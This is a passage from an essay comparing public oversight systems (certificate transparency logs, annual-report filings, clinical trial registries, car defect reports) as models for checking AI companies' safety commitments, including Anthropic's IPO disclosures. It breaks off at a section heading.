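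Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives a detailed timeline. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly. It had revoked nine of them before anyone complained, one after about a minute and another after six weeks, but it kept issuing new ones. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

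Someone finally raised the problem on the technology forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Cloudflare received a report through its bug-reporting programme the next day, but staff misjudged it, and misjudged a second one almost 22 hours later. On September 3 Cloudflare's team noticed a message on a public mailing list. The same day, Zhang (2025) told Mozilla's list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid.

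Cloudflare replied to the message within 34 minutes and soon contacted Fina and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic writes that Fina heard about the problem from Microsoft, although Cloudflare's timeline shows that Cloudflare had also contacted Fina. A certificate authority may well pay more attention to a message from a company that can stop trusting its certificates.

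Cloudflare admits that it should have caught the certificates much earlier. Its monitor, which alerts customers to unexpected certificates, didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numeric addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare also hadn't filtered the alerts for its own domains well enough. There were too many for staff to review by hand, so it hadn't switched them on for all its domains. Flagging only certificates from authorities Cloudflare doesn't use would probably have removed most of the irrelevant alerts.

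It was also lucky that the certificates were logged at all. Browsers require receipts, but most of the software that sends requests to 1.1.1.1 doesn't, so an attacker could have used unlogged certificates just as well. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla had never trusted Fina by default, but Microsoft did. In *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Jeremy Rowley recalls that Microsoft had almost required authorities to log their certificates but changed the policy before it took effect.

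### How much the monitors miss

Few website owners could read the logs themselves. Li and colleagues calculated that in the second half of 2018, keeping up with all the active logs meant downloading about 7.8 million records a day, or 44 gigabytes. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) suggests that monitoring services appeared because of this burden. An owner who relies on one has to trust that it finds everything.

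Li and colleagues searched five services for certificates belonging to the 1,000 most popular websites. They had no complete list to check against, so they compared each service with the combined results of all five. The best service, Censys, missed 12.6% of the combined total, and Google's service missed 52.3%. The results were much better for less popular sites, where Censys never missed more than about 1%.

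Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), a team that included several of the same researchers, followed six services for 52 days in early 2020 for *Certificate Transparency Revisited*. The share of the study's 964,050 certificates that a service failed to return at least once ranged from 8.4% to 65.7%. These figures make some of the services look worse than they were. crt.sh, a free search site run by the certificate authority Sectigo, had the lowest share, and all of its missing certificates were only late. Most of Facebook's were missing because its service split long results into pages incorrectly.

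Other faults could have helped an attacker. Entrust's service was case-sensitive, so a search for "www.facebook.com" would have missed a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", although browsers treat the two names as the same.

Ayer, who founded the monitoring company SSLMate, strongly disputes the earlier study. In Kimura's *Reliability of Monitors* (2023), a mailing-list thread, he says the researchers read only the first page of his service's results and counted certificates that browsers wouldn't have accepted. He adds that they couldn't show him a single valid certificate it had missed. Ayer has a business to defend, but Sun and colleagues also found no bugs in SSLMate's service. They did find faults in Facebook's and Google's services. Facebook took almost ten months to fix its page-splitting error, and Google fixed one bug but said people shouldn't use its search tool for serious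 security analysis.

The studies therefore show that an owner who relied on one badly chosen service could have missed a dangerous certificate, not that monitoring in general is unreliable. Their data is also old, and *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) found that Censys picked up new certificates from most logs soon after publication. But Zhang, Guo and colleagues showed in *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates* (2025) that certificates with malformed international characters can still mislead some monitors, though they found no sign that anyone had exploited this.

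When a monitor sends no alerts, its customer can't easily tell whether there was nothing to report or the monitor missed something. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposes that monitors issue receipts too, so that owners could test a monitor or use several to check one another. In Kimura's thread, Matt Palmer suggests the simpler remedy of choosing a monitor whose contract promises complete results. That does not protect people who use a free service.

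### What the system needs

Certificate Transparency depends on five conditions, and the two cases met them to different degrees.

| Condition | Google, 2015 | Cloudflare, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities log nearly everything | Chrome required it for one type of certificate | The software at risk mostly didn't require it, but Fina logged the certificates anyway |
| Programs can read the entries | Yes | Yes, but Cloudflare's alerts didn't cover numeric addresses |
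| Each entry has an owner with a direct stake | Google | Cloudflare |
| Alerts cost little to check | Google found the entry within four days | Staff received too many to review |
| Someone can punish the authority | Chrome could reject Symantec's certificates | Microsoft could reject Fina's |

Domain owners have a stake in catching false certificates, which largely removes the volunteer's dilemma. Google would suffer from a false google.com certificate, and it can tell immediately whether it ordered one. But Cloudflare, with as strong a stake as any owner and more expertise than almost all of them, still missed 12 certificates because its alerts were badly designed. A sentence in an AI company's safety framework has no such owner, so even a perfect automatic tracker would have nobody obvious to alert.

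Browsers enforce the logging rule without waiting for an investigation. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes a week when a monitor operator caught 16 authorities making logging mistakes. Some or all of the main browsers rejected the resulting certificates, so the authorities' customers had an immediate reason to complain. Deciding whether to stop trusting an authority altogether takes much longer, as the Symantec case showed.

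### Who pays

Certificate authorities, browser makers and other internet companies run the logs. Sectigo's *What Is Certificate Transparency?* says Sectigo operates its own logs and sponsors logs run by other organisations. Authorities have a commercial reason to help, since they can't sell website certificates that browsers reject.

Website owners can pay for monitoring or use free tools. Four of the six services that Sun and colleagues studied were free. Of the other two, Censys charged heavy users about 4 cents a search and SSLMate about 0.2 cents. These prices are small compared with the damage a false certificate could do to a bank. Free tools matter even to large companies. Cloudflare's staff, for example, used crt.sh to investigate the 1.1.1.1 certificates. But operators can withdraw free tools at any time, and Google had suspended its search service by the time the study came out.

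According to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*, monitors often overloaded the logs by downloading too many entries too quickly. Log operators responded by limiting download speeds, so monitors took longer to find false certificates.

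## Annual reports of listed companies

Investors read the annual reports of companies they own for much the same reason website owners check certificate logs, which is to protect themselves. Some can also make money by spotting a problem first. Yet very few people opened these reports when they came out, and investors seem to have missed warnings they would have found by comparing the text with the previous year's. Some of Anthropic's statements about AI safety have also come under securities law since the company sold shares to the public in November 2026.

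### What companies must file

Nearly every American company with publicly traded shares must file an annual report, called a Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. In it, the company describes its business and the risks it faces, discusses its results and presents audited accounts. It also files a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files an S-1, which contains much of the same information as a 10-K.

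The chief executive and the finance chief must certify each 10-K, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Investors can sue if they lose money because the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something a reasonable investor would consider important. The law is stricter about an S-1. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated carefully.

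The SEC must also review every listed company's reports at least once every three years, which makes this a case of police-patrol oversight. But its staff don't vouch for what they review, so readers still have to judge it for themselves. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

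### How few people open them

In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) counted requests for annual reports in the logs of the SEC's public website from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report (10-K) only 28.4 times immediately after the company filed it. Companies without publicly traded shares, some of which must file because they have sold bonds, attracted nearly as many requests, so having thousands of shareholders evidently added few readers.

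The count leaves out investors who get the reports from a data service such as Bloomberg, and one analyst's reading may guide a fund with many clients. Even so, 28 is very low for a document that a company's officers can go to prison for falsifying.

The reports have also become much harder to read. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), published in the Journal of Finance in 2020, found that the average 10-K grew about sixfold in length between 1995 and 2014, while the number of edits from one year to the next grew more than twelvefold. The study examined whether investors were missing anything important in those edits.

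### A trading strategy based on rewording

They collected the quarterly and annual reports that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014 and used a program to compare each one with the same company's report from a year earlier. Two of their four similarity measures compare the words in the reports, one counts the edits needed to turn the old text into the new one, and the last uses an ordinary side-by-side comparison.

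The simplest of the four is the Jaccard score. If *A* is the set of different words in the old report and *B* the set in the new one, the score is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. Cohen and colleagues' main example, the medical products company Baxter International, shows how it works. In its report for 2008, Baxter warned that its Colleague infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients, might lead to "additional charges". A year later it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The first sentence contains 15 different words. The second keeps them all and adds five, so the score for this sentence is 15/20, or 0.75.

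Cohen and colleagues then tested a strategy of buying shares in the fifth of companies that had changed their reports least and selling short the fifth that had changed them most. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. After allowing for the usual explanations of share returns, the strategy would have earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or up to 7% a year. With $1 million of shares bought and $1 million sold short, that is $3,400 to $5,800 a month before costs.

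Strategies based on changes to particular parts of the reports earned even more. One based on language about lawsuits earned over 8.5% a year, and one based on the risk factors section earned over 22%. The 22% figure is the most striking result from many tests, and companies have had to include that section only since 2005, so the 7% figure is a safer guide to how much investors were missing.

### Why the authors blame inattention

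Baxter filed its 2009 annual report on February 23, 2010. It mentioned the Food and Drug Administration 71% more often than the previous year's report and the Colleague pump 182% more often. The share price barely moved for two months. In late April, the New York Times reported that the agency was tightening its rules on infusion pumps. On May 4, it reported that Baxter was recalling its own pumps. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles and had not recovered six months later.

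An investor who compared the two reports would have had two months to act, although the new wording didn't reveal that a recall was coming. Cohen and colleagues also chose this example knowing how it ended. The average over all listed companies is better evidence and follows the same pattern.

Earlier researchers had noticed that share prices were reacting less and less to changes in annual reports, and concluded that the reports had become less informative. Cohen and colleagues also found no reaction on the day of filing. But prices fell over the following months, as the bad news came out in the press or in the company's results, so the changes must have contained information. If investors had understood the changes but traded slowly, prices should have dropped at first and then drifted lower. The losses also lasted for at least 18 months, so they weren't simply a later overreaction. Betting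 against the companies that had changed their reports wasn't hard either, because they were larger on average than the others and fairly cheap to sell short.

The layout of the reports may be part of the problem. Companies print last year's figures beside this year's in nearly every financial table, but they don't do the same with the text.

NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* also uses SEC records of who downloaded which report and when. When investors downloaded this year's and last year's reports together, prices reacted more strongly at filing and moved less afterwards. This fits the explanation well, though investors may have looked more closely at companies they already suspected.

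About 86% of the changes were negative in tone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because shareholders' lawsuits mostly accuse companies of hiding bad news, so omitting a warning is riskier than omitting a success. If so, the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose more but also makes each disclosure easier to miss.

There is little public evidence on whether the strategy still works. In June, Advisor Perspectives (2026), a website for financial advisers, published a commentary by investors who had rebuilt the signal from filings going back to the mid-1990s. They used the Jaccard score and presented it as suitable for long-term investors. People who use or sell such strategies have a reason to think well of them, so this isn't an independent test. The returns have probably shrunk, since anyone can now run the comparison at almost no cost and each investor who does leaves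 less profit for the next.

This competition is the main difference from the volunteer's dilemma. An investor who finds a warning in a 10-K can profit from it until the price moves, so each reader can earn more when fewer people read the reports.

The method would be much less useful for checking an AI company's promises. When Tarn AI changed "before release" to "before general release", its framework's Jaccard score would have stayed at exactly 1 if the word "general" already appeared elsewhere in the document. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies can tolerate missing such a change because the strategy only has to be right on average, but someone worried about Tarn's untested model needs to catch it.

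### Who uncovers fraud

A company may also lie consistently from year to year, and comparing its reports won't reveal that. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who exposed the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They collected 216 cases from shareholders' lawsuits, excluding suits that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums.

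Employees found the largest share of the frauds, at 17%. WNN's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010) gives the shares for short sellers (14.5%), financial analysts (13.8%) and the SEC (6.6%). The media and industry regulators each accounted for about 13%, and auditors for about 10%. Auditors and the SEC, whose jobs include looking for such problems, together found about as many frauds as employees did. The study can't include frauds that nobody discovered, and it may miss some that lawyers had no reason to sue over.

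Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by who had access to the facts and who gained from revealing them. Employees often know the most but face severe consequences for speaking up. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Reputation was a weak incentive, except for journalists who broke large cases.

Money mattered more. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The law is most useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such lawsuits weren't available. The rewards may not explain the whole difference, because false bills may also be easier for health care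 workers to notice than false accounts are for other employees. But the difference is large enough to suggest that paying whistleblowers helps expose fraud.

### What each watcher earns

Suppose a short seller finds a false claim in a company's annual report. She borrows 10,000 shares, sells them at $100 each and publishes her finding. If the price falls to $80, she buys the shares back and makes $200,000, less the cost of borrowing them. She would make the same profit from a false accusation if enough people believed it, so she has a reason to exaggerate. But she loses money if the price rises, which gives her accusation some of the credibility that Bawn attributes to informants who have incurred real expense.

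Shareholders' lawyers usually take a percentage of what the company pays. They have to show that investors lost money, so in practice they wait for the share price to fall and rarely provide the first warning. They also have a reason to bring weak cases, because a company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Dyck and colleagues excluded small settlements for this reason.

Since 2010, US law has also rewarded people who report securities violations to the SEC. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of what the government collects, or $5 million to $15 million if it collects $50 million. This may tempt an employee to let a problem grow instead of helping to fix it early, although waiting risks someone else reporting it first. California's SB 53 offers no such reward.

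An employee of an AI company who discovers that it broke a safety promise could therefore earn far more by showing that the company misled investors than by showing that it endangered the public. The same evidence may support both claims, but the first requires that the promise mattered to investors.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic's S-1, filed on October 26, 2026, devotes 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan reported the same day, in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Two days later, Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

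Anthropic changed what it told investors about how fast AI was speeding up its own research. In October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold in its safety framework. In an amendment on November 2, it admitted that it had failed to notice such an acceleration in the past. The amendment also added a warning that Anthropic might soon meet the threshold, as Rijo (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10.

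Two days later, Zinner (2026) compared all three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, in a small newsletter that credits a bot as co-author. Zinner noticed that Anthropic had also deleted the sentence saying it had not designated any current model, and found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who followed only Anthropic's safety pages could have missed the news. METR's assessment and the strict liability for an S-1 probably helped bring the news out.

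Investors still can't check the forecasts behind this decision. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models.

Investors may also want to check whether the statement exaggerates the acceleration, while people worried about safety fear that Anthropic is understating it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Shareholders may therefore see faster progress as good news, and would be more likely to sue if it turned out to be exaggerated. They would have reason to complain about an understatement mainly if passing the threshold led to expensive precautions or delayed new models.

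The disclosure evidently didn't deter buyers. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). These figures don't show how much the threshold mattered to investors, because the shares had no market price before Anthropic announced it.

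### Who will check Anthropic's statements now

The 22 banks that handled the share sale had to investigate Anthropic's claims to protect themselves from lawsuits. Fund managers, short sellers and shareholders' lawyers now have a reason to keep checking those claims, and employees could earn an SEC reward. Together they are a much larger and better-paid group than the people who read system cards. Few of them know how to judge a claim about AI research, but a short seller could hire someone who does.

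Shareholders who find a problem can sell their shares or sue, but they have little power to change how Anthropic is run. Anthropic gives the founders' company 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company a stake worth $2 million is enough. A foundation that cares about AI safety could therefore buy enough shares to sue, though a court would probably give the directors wide discretion over how to balance those interests.

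Anthropic should file its first 10-K in early 2027. A 1995 law shields a listed company's predictions from many lawsuits if the company gives suitable warnings, but it doesn't cover predictions made in an initial public offering. Investors may therefore find it harder to sue over a prediction about AI progress in the 10-K than over the same prediction in the S-1.

### Harms that don't move a share price

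Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said much less about the risks to everyone else. Securities law more or less guarantees this, since a harm to the public is material only if it also matters to investors. If a company worth $500 billion has to pay $50 million to people its model has hurt, it loses 0.01% of its value, far less than its shares may move on an ordinary day. If the victims can't prove what happened, or don't know that AI was involved, the company may pay nothing.

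Some risky decisions may raise a company's share price. If Tarn AI were listed, giving its untested model to business partners would bring in revenue sooner, and shareholders would have reason to object only if they expected an accident or a penalty. If every developer takes the same risk, an investor has little reason to sell one company's shares and buy another's.

The worst outcomes are the hardest for short sellers to bet on. A short seller who is certain that an AI system will kill everyone can't profit from that outcome, because nobody would be left to pay her. She might profit earlier if other investors came to share her fear, but that would be a bet on their opinions, and they could easily stay calm until it was too late.

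Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus covering the risks to the public. This would put useful information in one place, but investors would have no more reason to read it than to read a system card, and someone would still have to pay people to check it.

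## Registries of clinical trials

Medicine has public registries where researchers record what they will measure before a trial begins, so anyone can compare the plan with the published paper. A doctor who notices a misreported drug trial usually earns nothing from it, whereas an investor can profit from spotting a changed warning in an annual report. In 2015 a team at the University of Oxford checked 67 trials against their registered plans, found hundreds of undeclared changes and obtained two corrections. Some of the same people later built a website that names sponsors who miss a legal deadline for publishing results.

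### Why researchers name the outcome first

An outcome is something a trial measures, such as the number of patients who have a heart attack within a year. The primary outcome is the main one researchers are supposed to use to judge whether the treatment worked.

Suppose a new drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 outcomes. By the usual standard, each outcome has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" effect by chance. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Researchers who could pick their primary outcome afterwards would often have a positive result to publish. They could do this without being dishonest, because people easily persuade themselves that the measure that worked was always the important one.

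If researchers register heart attacks as a trial's primary outcome and then focus their paper on blood pressure, readers can see the switch. Researchers may change an outcome for a good reason. Under the CONSORT guidelines, a standard for trial reports that 585 journals endorse, they should declare and explain the change in the paper.

The US National Library of Medicine runs the best-known registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. It held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Researchers can amend an entry, but the site keeps dated earlier versions, so they can't erase the original plan. In 2005, leading journals gave researchers a strong reason to register by refusing to consider unregistered trials.

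In the US, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) added a duty to report results. Under the Act and detailed rules in force since January 2017, the party responsible for a trial must post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. The responsible party is normally the sponsor, the company or institution that started the trial. The law covers many trials of drugs and medical devices, but not the earliest stage of drug testing or studies of surgical techniques. Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) points out that sponsors must report bad results as well as good ones, even if the product never reaches the market.

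### Checking 67 trials by hand

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's public list of endorsers.

For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol (the detailed plan) dated before the trial began. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public one. For the rest, the researcher used the registry entry or, if someone had amended it, the last archived version from before the trial began. The researcher then read the whole paper and its appendices, looking for each planned outcome and any new ones. A second person checked the work and a senior colleague repeated it. If the paper declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

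The plans named 915 outcomes. The papers left out 386 of them, including 19 primary outcomes, and added 365 that were not declared as new. Fifty-eight trials had at least one discrepancy, and the team sent the journal a short factual letter about each trial.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
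| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5, online |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2, online |

The Lancet gave readers two weeks to send a letter about a paper, but took an average of 150 days to print the team's letters. By then many doctors had presumably read the papers without the criticism.

Goldacre and colleagues reported that the project took between one and seven hours per trial. At the midpoint of four hours, 67 trials would take 268 hours. The team also met several times a week, typically for two hours or more. Three two-hour meetings a week with six people would add 216 hours over six weeks. The total is about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, or 21 hours per published letter, not counting a year of correspondence. The team had planned to continue but stopped because of the workload and the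 rejections.

### How the editors argued back

NEJM and JAMA said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome. This is hard to accept, because the papers in the study included an average of 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them as new. JAMA also said that errors in a registry were a matter for the people who ran it. Editors at Annals wrote that planning outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship" and that a trial's original plan might be wrong. But CONSORT allows researchers to change a bad plan if they disclose the change.

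NEJM told the team that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registration. That is true, but the comparison can take up to seven hours, and few readers will spend that long, especially if they hope someone else will do it.

NEJM also gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the team's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. One concerned a test for the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The editors pointed to a result from the fourth week of treatment, but the two results can differ because a drug may suppress a virus only while the patient takes it. The team rejected all six. It was judging criticism of its own work, but it had published its full working for anyone to check, and it acknowledged two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

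The editors were more persuasive when they questioned whether the omissions mattered. Most of the missing outcomes were secondary, and the letters didn't try to show that omitting them had changed a trial's conclusions. NEJM received 20 letters although its papers had correctly reported all but one of their primary outcomes. The team avoided judging importance to keep its letters factual, which probably also made them easier to dismiss as pedantic. But 13 trials, about one in five, left out a primary outcome altogether, which is harder to excuse.

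The BMJ corrected one trial report. After the drug company Gilead refused to release a trial's protocol, Annals corrected a statement that the protocol was available on request. In April 2016 Annals also began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, though it said it had planned this before the complaints. The team had a dated plan and a published standard to compare each paper with, but only the editors who had approved the papers could act on its findings.

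### A website that lists late results

A program can check whether a trial's results are missing much more easily than whether a paper matches the trial's plan. *The TrialsTracker* (Powell-Smith, Goldacre and colleagues, 2016) introduced a tool that took completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, searched for their results there and in PubMed, an index of medical papers, and published totals for each sponsor. The tool linked trials to results by registration number, so it could overlook results that didn't include one. Another group used its data in *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency*, then looked further into 12 trials and found some of the results it had counted as missing on a European register and company websites.

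The Oxford team launched a new version on February 19, 2018. It largely avoids this problem because the law requires sponsors to post results under the trial's own entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, and a journal article doesn't satisfy that requirement. The deadline is also much harder to dispute than the hedged promises the Midas Project checked OpenAI's system cards against.

The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains how the tracker identifies overdue trials. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't publish which trials the law covers, so the tracker works this out from other details in each entry. It accounts for sponsors with official permission to delay and gives all others 30 days beyond the deadline. It then marks the trial as overdue, lists the sponsor's name and the number of days overdue, and ranks the sponsors.

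The tracker also calculates the largest fine the sponsor could face. For a trial that is *d* days past its deadline, where *d* is more than 30, this is

$11,569 × (*d* − 30).

A sponsor that is 130 days late could therefore owe $1,156,900. After a year, the Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker* put the total at more than $2 billion. But these figures assume that the FDA sends every sponsor a formal notice the day after the deadline. On the other hand, the tracker still uses the 2018 rate, and the maximum had risen to $14,724 a day by 2025, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

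In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) used the same approach to study 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of the trials, and had done so on time for 40.9%. According to Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view*, the on-time rate was 50% for industry-sponsored trials and 34% for the others, many of them run by universities.

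### Ten notices and no fines

Before fining a sponsor, the FDA sends a "pre-notice" asking it to correct the problem, then a formal notice that gives it another 30 days. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the agency's own list, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, still listed no penalties. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that the agency sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

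A sponsor can therefore leave results unreported for years at little risk. The biotech company Acceleron was nearly three years late in submitting its results when it received the first formal notice, in April 2021. It submitted them the next day and paid no fine.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to act more often. The agency granted the petition only in part (FDA, 2024). Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* explains that the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines. The National Institutes of Health, which funds many university trials, has sent institutions more than 300 letters about possible violations since a critical government audit in August 2022.

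On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. By its own analysis, 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers had no results on the site. The figure in the 2019 study was 36.2%. The drop doesn't show that sponsors have become more punctual, because the two studies selected trials differently and sponsors of the older trials have had several more years to post overdue results.

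Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, both lawyers, say that in their experience the cause is usually a missed deadline, a departed employee or confusion over who was responsible. The 2019 figures fit their explanation better. Companies have more money at stake in a bad result than universities do, yet they reported on time more often. Sponsors with many trials also did much better than those with few, probably because they employ people to handle the paperwork. If the lawyers are right, reminders should help with many late trials, though not when a company is hiding something.

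### Whether naming sponsors works

The Oxford team also runs a tracker for the European Union's register, where sponsors had reported only 49% of the trials due by January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute. The most encouraging evidence comes from British universities. Four months after the tracker's launch, the Bennett Institute's *Trial reporting at UK universities* noted that King's College London had improved dramatically. By June 2021, a group of 20 British universities had reached a reporting rate of 91%.

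Parliament probably deserves part of the credit, because in October 2018 a House of Commons committee told every university to aim for 100%. Applied Clinical Trials' *Naming and Shaming is Driving Improvements in Reporting of Clinical Trial Results* gives much of the credit to Till Bruckner, a campaigner who criticised individual sponsors and regulators on social media. Because these efforts overlapped, nobody can say how much the tracker achieved by itself. But it gave the politicians and campaigners a current list of names, and universities that depend on public money had reason to care what MPs thought.

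The American tracker also named sponsors, but DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found no improvement in compliance between July 2018 and September 2019. Their monthly data began in March 2018, after the tracker's launch, so they could have missed an early effect. Some sponsors told the team that they used the tracker to find their own overdue trials, but evidently too few did so to raise the overall rate.

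FDA action had a clearer effect. Bruckner's *Guest blog*, an edited extract from DeVito's doctoral thesis, reports that sponsors posted results for 91 overdue or newly due trials in the week after the FDA's notice to Acceleron, the highest weekly total the tracker had recorded. The weekly total stayed at 70 or more for four weeks, a level it had rarely reached before, then fell back to normal. This happened only once, but the timing makes chance an unlikely explanation. The notice to one small company seems to have scared many others into posting results, until they saw that the FDA was sending few more notices.

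DeVito recommended that the FDA send reminders to large numbers of sponsors, which it did in 2026. Europe may be moving in the same direction. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reports that sponsors there post only 48% of results within the legal deadline, even after eight years of public naming, and that the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures.

### Who pays for the tracker

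American taxpayers fund ClinicalTrials.gov and the FDA. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, funded the 2020 study. Building the tracker took a software engineer, a researcher and a senior academic. Someone must also maintain it, and money for maintenance is harder to find.

The FDAAA TrialsTracker stopped updating in February 2024 and didn't resume until March 2025. The Bennett Institute's *The FDAAA TrialsTracker is Back Online!* (2025) explains that some of its software had become outdated, and a redesign of ClinicalTrials.gov had broken the part that found newly submitted results. Grants for academic software rarely cover maintenance after the research ends, so staff had to put funded projects first and make the repairs when they found time.

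In early November 2026, the team was updating the data about once a week and asking visitors to fund the work. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the tracker's home page, still said the tracker existed because the FDA was failing to track compliance publicly. During the 13 months when the tracker was not operating, the FDA sent one formal notice.

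## Defect reports on cars

Tens of thousands of drivers complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, every year, and its staff have to notice when a few of them describe the same dangerous fault. This is harder than finding overdue results in a clinical trial registry, which a program can do. For more than ten years NHTSA received reports about a General Motors (GM) ignition switch that could shut off a moving car and disable its airbags, but it never investigated the switch. An engineer working for the parents of a driver who had died found the crucial evidence by comparing parts from salvage yards.

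### How NHTSA looks for defects

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation relies mainly on complaints from drivers, who can write, phone or fill in an online form. A law passed in 2000 also lets it demand early-warning data from manufacturers, which send counts of warranty claims, customer complaints and similar records every three months. They also send individual reports on deaths and injuries that someone has blamed on a vehicle, and field reports describing particular faults.

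*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), a DOT Office of Inspector General audit that the Secretary of Transportation requested after the GM recall, describes how NHTSA decided whether to investigate. Screeners who saw a possible pattern could propose an investigation. Senior staff then opened an investigation, declined the proposal, or referred it to a panel.

The head of the screening division and NHTSA's lawyers disagreed about how much evidence a proposal needed. The division head wanted each proposal to show frequent complaints, a severe hazard and an identified cause. The lawyers thought a severe hazard with either frequent complaints or an identified cause was enough to force a recall. The cause was especially hard for screeners to identify, because the office generally didn't use its power to demand a manufacturer's records until it had opened an investigation.

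About 70% of the investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls. One division chief worried that the office would lose credibility with manufacturers if it kept opening investigations that didn't lead to recalls. But an office that investigates only when it is fairly sure of a recall will probably miss dangerous faults that it doesn't yet understand.

### Eleven years of warnings

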